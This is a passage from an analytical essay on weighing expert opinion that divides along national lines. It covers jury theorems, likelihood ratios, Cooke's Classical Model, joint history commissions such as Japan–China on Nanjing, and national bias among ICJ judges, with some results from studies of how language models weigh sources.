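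The theorem gives an absurd result when applied to the 400 historians, with more certainty than anyone should have about Bohai. Each vote against the claim multiplies the odds against it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for it divides them by 1.5. The 240 rejections outnumber the 160 acceptances by 80, so the odds against the claim are 1.5 to the 80th power, or more than 100 trillion to one.

The national split shows that the assumptions of equal competence and independence are false. If they held, roughly the same share of historians would accept the claim in every country, but 90 percent accept it in country A and 10 percent in country B.

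Shared sources and methods also break the independence assumption, even among people who never influence one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* applies this to juries and expert panels. If both Tang histories are misleading about Bohai's founding, adding a thousand more readers of those histories won't correct the error.

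Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small ones. This is a fair reason to consult more historians, but it assumes that people are competent more often than not. If a compulsory textbook leaves each historian with only a 40 percent chance of being right, then by Condorcet's reasoning, adding historians makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The majority in a group of 101 would be wrong 98 percent of the time.

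### A worked example with likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios suit a yes-or-no claim better than averages do. If experts are independent, one multiplies their ratios together, so 200 historians with a ratio of two each would have a combined ratio 61 digits long. The model in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) limits the combined evidence of similar experts, measured on a logarithmic scale, to 1/ρ times one expert's, where ρ is the correlation between experts. At ρ = 0.5, the 200 historians would have a combined ratio of about 2², or four.

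Since a strongly correlated community counts as only a few independent opinions, a model can simplify further and treat each such community as a single witness that reports what most of its members believe. Suppose a claim favours Country A and the model starts with even odds on whether it is true.

Country A's experts would endorse the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.85 if it were false. Their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so it is very weak evidence. The experts of B, A's rival, would deny the claim with probability 0.85 if it were true and 0.95 if it were false, so their denial has a ratio of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. The two ratios multiply to exactly one, so odds that started even remain even.

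Outside experts would endorse the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so their endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true. Their endorsement therefore moves the odds from even to four to one, a probability of 80 percent.

Suppose instead that A's experts deny the claim, against their country's interest. They would do this with probability 0.05 if the claim were true and 0.15 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is one third. The odds fall to 1.19 to one, or about 54 percent. A's denial cancels most of the effect of the outside experts' endorsement, although A's endorsement added almost nothing to it.

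| What the experts conclude | Ratios for A, B and outsiders | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| A endorses, B denies, outsiders endorse | 1.12 × 0.89 × 4 | 80% |
| A denies, B denies, outsiders endorse | 0.33 × 0.89 × 4 | 54% |
| A endorses, B endorses, outsiders endorse | 1.12 × 3 × 4 | 93% |
| A endorses, B denies, outsiders divide evenly | 1.12 × 0.89 × 1 | 50% |

The third row resembles the debate over 1914 once many younger West German historians had sided with Fritz Fischer. The last row is the invented case of the 400 historians. The claim in that case is probably false judging by a worldwide headcount, but it is an open question on these numbers.

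#### When outsiders learned from one side

The calculation so far assumes that the outside experts judged the evidence for themselves. Suppose instead there is an even chance that they repeated what they had read in A's literature. A endorsed the claim, so they would now endorse it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it were true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it were false. The ratio drops from 4 to 1.5, and the result drops from 80 percent to 60. If they were certain to repeat A's view, the result would be 50 percent, the same as without their opinion.

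If the outside experts had learned from B's literature instead, the result would stay at 80 percent. B denied the claim, so outsiders who endorse it can't have been repeating B. The probabilities become 0.4 and 0.1, and the ratio is still four. A model should therefore discount outside experts only when they agree with the literature they learned from. This applies equally to an American historian who relied on British colonial files and one who relied on Chinese translations.

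### Weighting experts by their record

So far the probabilities have come from judging the conditions in which experts work. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model to measure experts' reliability directly. Before combining experts' estimates of something unknown, an analyst asks them calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

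For each question, the expert gives low, middle and high values that they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. If the counts are six, four, four and six, twelve true values fell outside the expert's range rather than the expected two, so the expert is badly overconfident.

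Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. For the overconfident expert, it is far below one in 100,000. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can do well by answering "between zero and a million". The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor.

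Researchers have also used the method on political subjects. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts estimated future prices, and an independent facilitator wrote calibration questions about past price changes.

The results suggest that testing experts is worthwhile. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of those 33. Equal weighting makes sense if experts differ only by luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested whether luck could explain the differences by randomly scrambling panels, and report in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that it could not.

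These comparisons probably overstate how well the method works. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier set of 45 comparisons because they scored the method with its own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. A fairer test would check the experts' answers to the real questions, but the correct answers to those rarely become known. On a simpler measure that Cooke has since reported, the average error was 2.2 times the true value with performance weights and 3.8 times with equal weights. He also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed, and he advises looking for better experts rather than more of them.

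Historians and lawyers seldom have suitable calibration questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) says the best ones come from the experts' own field and concern events that haven't happened yet, but no future event will settle who founded Bohai. An archaeologist could ask colleagues to predict the radiocarbon date of a sample still in the laboratory, and a lawyer could predict a court's next ruling. But a lawyer can predict rulings well and still be wrong about the law, and a good record on pottery may not carry over to the nation's founders. The most useful questions would be ones where the expert's country has a stake and the answer is still in a sealed archive. Katyn turned out to be such a question, but one question can't show whether an expert is well calibrated.

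### The model as one more witness

Under the fifth candidate rule, the model judges the evidence directly. The model's judgment has some value as evidence, but it learned to interpret history from historians. Its opinion is therefore correlated with theirs, most strongly with the opinions of those who published the most text.

If a model has already counted the experts, adding its own impression at full strength counts some of them twice. Suppose the outside experts have brought the probability of a claim to 80 percent, and the model's own reading supports the claim. Working independently, the model would reach that reading with probability 0.7 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false, so an independent reading would raise the probability to 90 percent. If there is an even chance that the model only repeated the outsiders' conclusion, the probability rises to 84 percent.

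Whether a model deserves even a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3 depends on how well it judges sources, and recent tests of this have had mixed results. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented scenarios with conflicting reports. In one test, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and counted how often the models' answers followed. Most of the stronger models could say which source had the better record, but they differed greatly in whether they used that record to answer.

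| Model | Names the source with the better record | Change in answers when the records are swapped | Change in answers when reports come from separate observations instead of a shared one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

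The last column matters most for a national split because it shows whether a model takes into account that two reports have one origin. GPT-6 Sol seems not to, but its answers changed by 42 points in a simpler test where two speakers either shared one observation or had one each, so the result depends on how the evidence is arranged. These questions had no correct answer, so a large change shows that a model used the information, but not that it used it well. Instructions can help. When Zhang and colleagues added a written principle for weighing evidence to an organised list of the facts, two mid-sized Qwen models became 39 and 47 points more responsive to the sources' records.

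Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which one of four sources backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the number of customers surveyed. The impossible statistics pulled the models' estimates towards that source about 74 percent as strongly as valid ones did. The same models could often identify the flaw when they saw the claim alone. Telling them to check the numbers made some of them more sceptical of valid statistics as well as impossible ones. A model might therefore give too much weight to a national literature that looks rigorous, with tables and technical vocabulary. Historical arguments contain fewer statistics than this test did, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

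#### Asking other models

Consulting models from several companies may not solve this, because their judgments may not be independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and found that the nine were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

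Unanimous mistakes are the main danger, because they can't be detected from the answers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If they are independent, all of them are wrong on about one question in 20 million. This rises to about one in 2,000 when the simulation's underlying variables have a correlation of 0.2, and about one in 66 when the correlation is 0.5.

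Better models don't necessarily make more varied mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. In one test, the three models' errors correlated at 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models were equivalent to 3.75 on the same questions, but their majority was right only 60 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the majority of the three. The effective number measures only how much experts repeat one another, so a small group that knows the subject can still beat a more varied group that doesn't.

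Cooke's method is easier to apply to models than to historians, because a developer can write as many calibration questions as it needs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), his weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models. The problem of national stakes remains, because a model can do well on general questions and still favour one country's account of its past.

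### What survives if the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured the chance that Country A's historians would endorse a false claim, so a critic can fairly say that 0.85 is a guess and that calculating with it only makes it look scientific. The degree of dependence is also a guess, and the combined answer is quite sensitive to it, according to *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that people's direct estimates of a correlation varied less than estimates obtained in other ways, but estimates that agree can still be wrong.

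A model can try a range of values for the correlation ρ within each group and keep only the conclusions that hold throughout. If ρ is between 0.3 and 0.7 among the 200 historians, they count as 3.3 to 1.4 independent people. If ρ is between 0.05 and 0.2 among the 20 outsiders, they count as 10.3 to 4.2. The outsiders therefore count for more in every combination.

The contrast between experts who support their own country and those who contradict it also holds over a wide range. The next table starts from even odds and uses only A's testimony.

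| Pressure on A's experts | Chance of endorsing if true, if false | Probability after they endorse | Probability after they deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.99, 0.95 | 51% | 17% |
| As in the main example | 0.95, 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
| Light | 0.90, 0.60 | 60% | 20% |

In every row, a denial moves the probability much further than an endorsement does. A denial has less effect if A's dissenters have reasons unrelated to the evidence. For example, if the chance of endorsing were 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.94 when it is false, a denial would lower the probability only to 45 percent.

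The exact cancellation of A and B is more fragile, because it requires the two countries' experts to be equally constrained. Suppose B's historians are less constrained, and would deny the claim with probability 0.4 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false. Their denial is then substantial evidence against the claim, and the main result falls from 80 percent to 67. A model should therefore check the conditions in each country before assuming that rival experts' opinions cancel out.

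The 54 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 41 percent if the outsiders' chances of endorsing are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and rises to 73 percent if they are 0.9 and 0.1. The starting odds also matter. Someone who gave the claim a 20 percent chance before hearing the experts would end the main example at 50 percent instead of 80. A model that gets such different results from reasonable guesses should not report any of them. It can say that the experts' testimony leaves the question open, or use a term from a fixed scale of confidence like the IPCC's, and explain that A's own experts rejected a claim that would have helped their country.

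## Using joint commissions when historians divide

In a joint history commission, historians from two countries meet for several years, criticise one another's drafts and publish work on their countries' shared past. The people with the strongest motive to refute a claim can challenge it before publication, which rarely happens with an article written for colleagues at home.

Commissions differ in who appoints the members, who picks the topics, whether the two sides write one text or two, and who decides what to publish. A model needs this information before it draws conclusions from a report.

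| Commission | Who set it up or chose members | Form of the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–Polish, from 1972 | The two countries' commissions for UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency | Agreed recommendations for textbooks | 26 recommendations on history in 1976; a four-volume joint textbook from 2016 to 2020 |
| Slovenian–Italian, 1993–2000 | The two governments | One agreed account | Unanimous report on the years 1880–1956 |
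| Japan–South Korea, 2002–05 and 2007–10 | The two governments | Parallel papers, with comments | Two full reports and a few agreed points |
| Japan–China, from 2006 | The two governments | Parallel papers, without comments | A report in 2010 that leaves out the years after 1945 |
| Bulgarian–North Macedonian, from 2018 | The two governments | Agreed recommendations on textbooks and commemorations | Several agreements in 2022; deadlock in 2026 |

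### How Japan and China wrote about the same war

After violent anti-Japanese demonstrations in China in April 2005, Japan's foreign minister proposed a joint study, and the two countries' leaders agreed to it in October 2006, according to The Japan Times' *both sides of the story* (2010). Each government chose ten scholars, who could bring in outside authors, according to the two chairs' preface to the first-phase report, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *第１期「日中歴史共同研究」報告書*. The committee chose the topics, and for the modern period it also listed subjects that both sides had to cover. For each topic, a Japanese and a Chinese author each wrote a paper, exchanged drafts, argued about them and revised. The chairs stress that the papers give their authors' views and not an agreed position.

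The committee never tried to write a single history. In History News Network's *China-Japan history project ends*, Shinichi Kitaoka, the Japanese chair, calls that impossible in the time available. In *The Three Phases of Japan-China Joint-History Research*, Kawashima Shin (2010), another Japanese participant, describes the aim as mutual understanding in the spirit of "agree to disagree". The Chinese chair, Bu Ping (步), in *笔谈“中日共同历史研究”*, a forum in a Chinese journal, similarly presents the project as a place for each side to explain its views and hear the other's. The lack of a joint text was therefore planned and doesn't show how much the historians disagreed.

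The two sides agreed on much about Nanjing, then China's capital, which Japanese troops captured on December 13, 1937. Both papers say that the troops massacred prisoners of war and civilians, and committed rape, looting and arson on a large scale. Both link the killing partly to poor supplies. The two sides also agreed that Japan had waged a war of aggression.

Much of the press led with the disagreements, as in AFP's *New study on Nanking fails to bridge Japan, China history divide*. Two American historians, Merkel-Hess and Wasserstrom, argue in *A New Consensus on the Rape of Nanking* that the bigger news was how far historians appointed by both governments agreed about the atrocities and about who was mainly responsible for the war. According to China Daily's *Japan admits war 'act of agression'* (2010), Japan had never before used the word "aggression" for the war of 1937–45. That exaggerates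 the novelty, since Prime Minister Tomiichi Murayama had apologised for Japan's "colonial rule and aggression" in 1995. But the Japanese passage on Nanjing is better evidence than an apology, because its author, Junichiro Shoji, worked at the defence ministry's research institute and readers can check his footnotes.

### How many people died at Nanjing

The Chinese and Japanese papers both cite the verdicts of two war crimes tribunals. The Japanese paper also gives a range of estimates by researchers in Japan. It explains that estimates differ because historians define an unlawful killing differently, cover different areas and periods, and trust burial records and population figures to different degrees.

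The historian Bob Tadashi Wakabayashi, in *Iris Chang Reassessed*, shows how much the area and period matter by giving two answers himself.

| Who gives the figure | Area and period | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo tribunal, 1948 | The city and its surroundings, first six weeks | More than 200,000 |
| Nanjing tribunal, 1947; China's position follows it | Not stated in either paper | More than 300,000 |
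| Researchers in Japan, according to the Japanese paper | Varies | 20,000, 40,000 and other figures, up to 200,000 |
| Wakabayashi, wide definition | The city and six neighbouring counties, December 1937 to early March 1938 | Between 100,000 and 200,000 |
| Wakabayashi, narrow definition | Inside the city walls, six weeks | Under 50,000 |

A historian who says 40,000 and one who says 150,000 may agree about what happened but use different definitions. But even under the wide definition, Wakabayashi's estimate doesn't reach 300,000, so some of the disagreement is about facts.

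Much of that dispute concerns burials. The Nanjing tribunal counted more than 190,000 people killed in groups and more than 150,000 killed separately, whose bodies charities had collected. One charity, Chongshantang, reported burying 112,266 people, a figure some Japanese writers doubt. Without those burials, the tribunal's total would be about 230,000, not far above the highest estimate in the Japanese paper. One of the doubters, Masaaki Tanaka, called the whole massacre a fabrication, so his doubt is worth little by itself. But he also argued that the charity could not have buried so many people so quickly, and other historians can test that argument against the records.

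Scholars elsewhere disagree about how precisely the number of victims can be known. Wakabayashi thinks current research can't narrow his ranges. Jean-Louis Margolin, in *Japanese Crimes in Nanjing, 1937-38*, thinks there is enough evidence to establish the number with reasonable precision. David Askew complained in *New Research on the Nanjing Incident* (2004) that the public debate in Japan tended to collapse into "largely meaningless semantics".

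A model can say without hedging that Japanese troops massacred people at Nanjing on a large scale, since the Japanese paper says so and the lowest estimate it cites is 20,000. For any larger figure, the model should state the area and period covered if the source gives them. If it offers "between 20,000 and 300,000" with no explanation, readers will think historians know much less than they do.

### What changed between the drafts

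Zhang Lianhong (張), who wrote the Chinese passage on Nanjing, later described in *学術対話* ("Academic Dialogue") how the two sides revised their drafts. They discussed Nanjing at meetings in Kagoshima in March 2008 and in Jinan that May.

The first Japanese draft called the event the "Nanjing incident", mentioned the death toll only in a footnote and left out rape, looting and arson. After the Chinese members objected, Shoji put the word "massacre" in the heading and moved the death tolls into the main text. He also added that the army's general staff had written to the commander, Iwane Matsui, in January 1938 to demand better discipline.

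The first Chinese draft said that the Japanese army had carried out a policy of killing prisoners from the top down. The Japanese members replied that there was no uniform policy, and that some units killed prisoners while others released them. The draft had also treated the lack of prisoners in battle reports as a sign that units had killed them. The Japanese members said that reporting prisoners amounted to asking for food for them, so a unit might have released its prisoners or just not mentioned them. Zhang Lianhong then added a footnote naming one division, one regiment and one brigade for which evidence of an order survives. The main text still says that the whole army undoubtedly followed such a policy. A model should prefer the narrower claim that the footnote supports.

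After the Japanese members questioned the burial records, the final Chinese paper also dropped its statement that charities collected the bodies of the 150,000 people killed separately, but it kept the number. Zhang Lianhong explains that he had only about 3,000 characters and wanted to avoid starting a new argument. So the deletion isn't a concession about the death toll, although it is easy to mistake for one. It also leaves readers with less information for checking the toll.

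The fiercest argument was about what caused the deaths. Shoji wrote that the Chinese army's mistakes in defending the city, the collapse of its command and its failure to protect civilians were secondary reasons why so many people died. The Chinese members answered that Japan bore all the responsibility, because there would have been no massacre without the invasion. They did not object to discussing the same mistakes in a study of the city's defence. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about blame, and a model can describe the failed defence without implying that it makes the killers less guilty.

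The Chinese side made a concession about how the war started. In *Japan-China Historical Understanding for the Citizens Who Do Not Know the War*, Daqing Yang (2011) reviews a Japanese book about the project. One of the book's contributors notes that Chinese and Japanese participants came to agree that the first shot at the Marco Polo Bridge in July 1937 may well have been accidental. *A History That Opens the Future* (2005), a textbook that Chinese, Japanese and Korean historians and teachers wrote independently of their governments, had described a Japanese invasion without discussing whether the first shot was accidental.

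### What the committee did not publish

The committee planned to publish in 2008 but did not do so until January 31, 2010. At China's request, it withheld the part on the years after 1945, which was to cover the restoration of diplomatic relations and the teaching of history in both countries. The preface explains that many sources for the period are still closed and that the subject touches on current politics. The two sides also dropped a planned appendix listing their criticisms and remaining differences, because they thought short summaries would be hard to explain to non-specialists.

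The Japan Times suggested another reason, that China feared how the public would react to a passage on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but Kitaoka had denied to AFP that the two sides had clashed over mentioning it. Kawashima thought the Chinese government was reluctant to let its public read Japanese views that differed from the official account. Yang doubts this, because Chinese readers could already find such views in the media and in translated books. He thinks the government was more worried about seeming to endorse them. AsiaNews' *Chinese and Japanese study the difficult history of their relations* reports that the historians researched freely but that politicians, mainly Chinese, interfered with publication.

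These are guesses about a decision that China has not fully explained. But the preface also says that the historians had reached some common understanding on postwar questions, so a model that found nothing in the report on the postwar period would be wrong to conclude that the historians had nothing to say about it.

### Why some commissions reached a common text

The Slovenian–Italian commission agreed on the most. Its report describes how Fascist Italy suppressed the language and institutions of the Slovenes under its rule. It also describes how Yugoslav forces summarily executed several hundred people in 1945 and threw most of the victims into *foibe*, deep natural pits in the region. According to the report, the killers were partly taking revenge for Fascist violence, but they also appear to have followed a plan to remove opponents of communism and of Yugoslav rule. Both sides thus signed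 findings that were unwelcome to many people at home. One Italian member, Senator Lucio Toth, came from Zadar, which most of its Italians left during and after the war.

Members resigned, and the commission held no session between April 1996 and October 1999. It then met three times in nine months and adopted the report unanimously. The governments had made it independent and asked it to answer a historical question rather than rewrite a textbook.

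The German–Polish commission reached agreement on its 1976 recommendations partly by leaving out Katyn and the secret 1939 protocol in which Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland between them. Poland had a communist government allied with Moscow, and Polish historians could not have signed a text that mentioned either. The commission continued after communism fell, and historians from both countries later produced the joint textbook. France and Germany, which had cooperated on textbooks even longer, published a joint one in three volumes between 2006 and 2011.

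Japan and South Korea had a harder time, although both are democracies. JCIE's *Korea-Japan Joint Committee for Promoting History Studies* describes an earlier committee in which three members from each country spent three years studying how to encourage joint research. The full project began in 2002. South Korea wanted textbooks to reflect the project's findings, Japan refused, and the project stopped for two years after its first report. In 2010 both sides agreed that the name some Japanese textbooks used for a supposed Japanese outpost at Imna in southern Korea, the "Japanese headquarters", did not exist in the fourth century. This was a concession by the Japanese members, because colonial-era historians had used the outpost to justify Japan's rule over Korea. But the two sides still disagreed widely about the colonial period itself.

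Yang reports several explanations for these results. Tokushi Kasahara, the editor of the book he reviews, thinks the Korean project largely failed because it began with no clear goals or framework and because the choice of Japanese members was highly problematic. Yang finds this debatable and considers it an achievement that the project published its reports in full, with comments. Kitaoka and Kawashima argue that a real dialogue about history is possible only between democracies. The Korean project and the German–Polish recommendations of 1976 both fit this view poorly, although the omissions in those recommendations partly support it.

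The stakes may matter more than the type of government. The Bulgarian–North Macedonian commission deals with textbooks, national identity and, in practice, European Union membership, since Bulgaria blocked the start of North Macedonia's accession talks in 2020 partly over history. The Slovenian–Italian historians faced less pressure of this kind. The five commissions differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive.

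### How to use agreed, parallel and missing texts

A statement signed by both sides is strong evidence, mostly because one side signed against its own interest. Japanese agreement that Japan was the aggressor, for example, is much stronger evidence than Chinese agreement. For the first shot at the Marco Polo Bridge, the Chinese agreement matters. A model should therefore work out which side conceded each point before it gives weight to the fact that both agree.

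A vague sentence can satisfy both sides without either conceding anything. If the commission in the invented case says that a medieval king "belongs to the shared heritage of A and B", it has agreed only on a label. But if it agrees that the king paid tribute to B for thirty years, A's historians have given up a specific factual claim.

Parallel papers also give each side's best case after its opponents have attacked it, so a model can use them to explain the two positions fairly. Claims that appear in both papers deserve nearly as much weight as a signed agreement. A claim that appears in only one needs more care, because the other author may reject it, think it unimportant or have run out of space. For example, the Chinese paper discusses the military brothels that the Japanese army set up in Nanjing and the Japanese paper doesn't, but this is no evidence that Shoji doubted they existed.

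When a commission does not address a subject, the model should consult work published in places where scholars are free to write about it. In 1976, for example, a student could learn nothing about Katyn from the German–Polish recommendations, though books about it were on sale in London.

### Who chooses the members, and who is missing

A government can keep historians whose views it dislikes off a joint commission. If Country A appoints ten people who all accept the disputed claim, the 10 percent of its historians who reject it are not represented, and historians will appear more divided by nationality than they are. A government that wants better relations can instead appoint moderates, who may reach an agreement that most of their colleagues would reject.

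Historians themselves may also want reconciliation. In 1951, as France and West Germany were starting to integrate their coal and steel industries, a group of leading French and German historians agreed that the documents did not permit attributing a deliberate wish for a European war in 1914 to any government or people. The French side had conceded a great deal, so the rule about statements against interest would have given this conclusion considerable weight. Ten years later Fritz Fischer's book challenged it, and Gerhard Ritter, who had led the German side in 1951, was among his fiercest critics. The 1951 text fairly summarized what both sides were then willing to say, but it was out of date within a decade. A model should treat an agreement as evidence from the time it was written and check whether new documents have appeared since.

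Two countries can also reach an agreement that is unfair to a third. Most of the Italians who left Yugoslavia after the Second World War came from places that are now in Croatia, but Croatia had no seat on the Slovenian–Italian commission. The army that defended Nanjing belonged to the Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949, but Taiwan had no part in the Japan–China committee. Such agreements can be unfair to minorities too. In March 1943 the Bulgarian authorities occupying what is now North Macedonia rounded up more than 7,000 Jews, whom Germany murdered at Treblinka. Jewish communities have no delegation of their own on a commission that debates how to commemorate those years. A model should never ignore the research of people a commission left out just because the two governments' historians agree.

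The Bulgarian–North Macedonian commission has recently faced several of these difficulties at once. In 2022 its members agreed to recommend joint commemorations of several medieval figures, among them Tsar Samuel, whom historians in Skopje had long claimed as Macedonian. In the agreed text, they wrote that most historians today regard his state as the Bulgarian Empire, with its centre in what is now North Macedonia. The Macedonian members conceded the more contested point just after the European Union had opened accession talks on terms that Bulgaria accepted, so their agreement may have been partly diplomatic. Byzantine chroniclers, whose accounts provide a separate check, call Samuel's subjects Bulgarians.

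The commission has since stalled over the Archbishopric of Ohrid, a medieval church whose heads used the title "archbishop of Bulgaria". Alsat's *Bullgaria dhe Maqedonia ende larg pajtimit për çështjet historike* (2026), which relays the Bulgarian side's account, reports that the Macedonian members refused in June 2026 to approve a textbook recommendation that the commission had agreed two years earlier. Republika English's *Bulgaria did not agree to a joint honoring of the anti-fascist fight* (2026), which gives the Macedonian side's account, reports that the talks on Ohrid had gone as far as they could by December. The Bulgarian members had also rejected two proposals for joint commemorations, one of early resistance to Nazism, fascism and antisemitism in 1941 and one of the end of the Second World War.

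North Macedonia's government had changed in June 2024, and by September the new government had replaced the head of its team, Dragi Gjorgiev. Gjorgiev had publicly acknowledged that some Macedonian textbooks changed the word "Bulgarian" in historical sources to "Macedonian". He also criticised the new prime minister for accusing the commission of failing to defend national interests. If the Bulgarian account is right, the 2024 text still has some value as evidence about the archbishopric, because Macedonian historians accepted it when that was unpopular at home. The refusal two years later is weaker evidence, unless the new members can point to a document that their predecessors overlooked.

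## Weighing lawyers who divide over international law

Lawyers from two countries can seem to contradict each other when they are answering different questions. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, ruled that the United States had to review the cases of dozens of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to contact a consulate. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the ruling bound the United States under international law, but that American courts could not enforce it unless Congress passed a law. Texas executed Medellín that August. An American lawyer who thinks Texas acted within American law and a Mexican lawyer who thinks the United States broke international law are both right.

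A model should first work out which law a question is about. If it is one country's law, the model should rely on that country's statutes, courts and lawyers, however many foreign lawyers disagree. The International Court of Justice takes a similar approach. In a 2010 case about a Guinean businessman whom Congo had expelled, it held that each state interprets its own law in the first instance, and that the court would depart from that reading only if it was manifestly wrong. But a state's courts don't finally decide what the state owes other countries. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

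| Subject | Under national law | Under international law |
|---|---|---|
| José Medellín | Texas could execute him without the review | The United States owed him the review |
| Resources in the South China Sea | A Chinese statute of 1998 preserves China's "historic rights" | The treaty on the law of the sea decides whether they hold against the Philippines |
| Crimea | Part of Russia under Russia's constitution, part of Ukraine under Ukraine's | The rules on force and territory decide whose it is |

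Users often ask only whether something "is legal". A model should say which law its answer is based on, whatever it assumes about the user's country.

### What counts as law between states

Article 38 of the ICJ's Statute lists what the court applies:

1. treaties that the states in the dispute have accepted;
2. custom, meaning a general practice that states accept as law;
3. general principles of law that nations recognise;
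4. as "subsidiary means", court decisions and the teachings of "the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations".

"Publicists" is an old word for scholars of public law. Their role is subsidiary, so they can help show what a rule is but cannot create one. If 200 law professors in Country B interpret a treaty the same way, their agreement is evidence of what the treaty means, but a model can also read the treaty itself.

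Governments' positions matter more in international law than in history. Customary international law consists of what states do and accept as law, so their votes, protests and official statements are part of the evidence for it, whereas a parliament's vote on what happened in 1915 is no evidence about 1915. One state's claim is not enough to establish a custom, because the practice has to be general.

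Scholars still have influence, especially where treaties are vague and courts haven't ruled. Zammit Borda, Mandelbaum and Pelliconi report in *The ILC Study on Teachings as Subsidiary Means* that the ICJ seldom cites scholars by name, and that the ten it has cited most are all men from Western states. Only one of the top forty comes from the Global South, so few of "the various nations" have been represented so far.

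The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 lawyers from different regions, has been working on how to weigh these materials. The Commission adopted 13 draft conclusions on April 27, 2026, and commentaries on them in July, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). This was only a first reading, so the text may still change. The version in its *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) lists six criteria: how representative the material is, the quality of its reasoning, its authors' expertise, how far they agree, how states and others received it, and any mandate held by the body that produced it.

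The commission singles out teachings in which competent people from different legal systems and regions reach the same view. This rule suits a national split, since a Brazilian, an Egyptian and a Korean who agree probably had less training in common than three graduates of one law school. But the six criteria don't include whether the authors were free to disagree. Two hundred professors who would lose their posts for dissenting could score well on expertise and agreement. The list is open-ended, so a model can add independence to it.

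Under the same draft, national court decisions may also help "in certain circumstances". A French judgment on a foreign diplomat's immunity settles the matter in France, but elsewhere it is only one piece of evidence about the international rule.

### How judges vote when their own state is in court

The ICJ has fifteen judges, no two from the same country. They don't step aside when their own country is a party, and a party with no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose one for the case. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, analysed votes from 1946 to 2004 and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. Judges voted for their own state about 90 percent of the time, and they also favoured states about as wealthy as their own.

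Strong cases can't explain most of the judges' support for their own states, because the opposing state usually has a judge too. When both judges back their own states on the same point, at least one is wrong, so impartial judges would support their own side about half the time on average. A judge may still vote for the state sincerely, since states choose these extra judges partly for their known legal views. The bias also seldom decides a case, because the two national judges' votes tend to cancel out and most of the bench has no national tie to either party.

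Later studies support this finding. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, found that from 2005 to 2016 judges favoured their home or appointing states and states that share their language. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, placed judges on a scale according to who voted with whom, and found that they divide along similar lines to their home states in the UN General Assembly. He used only votes that were not unanimous, so his results don't show how often judges divide. Shared legal training could produce some of this pattern without any pressure from governments.

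These findings are a reason to look at individual votes. Suppose a judge backs the home state 98 percent of the time when it is right and 82 percent when it is wrong, which averages 90 percent if it is right in half its cases. A vote for the home state is then only 1.2 times as likely when the state is right as when it is wrong. A vote against it is nine times as likely when the state is wrong (18 percent versus 2 percent), so even odds become a 90 percent chance that the state is wrong. Nobody has measured those percentages separately, so these figures are only illustrative. In 1952 the British judge, Arnold McNair, agreed with the majority that the court had no jurisdiction over Britain's complaint about Iran's nationalisation of its oil. His vote was much better evidence than a vote for Britain would have been.

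### How training divides the field

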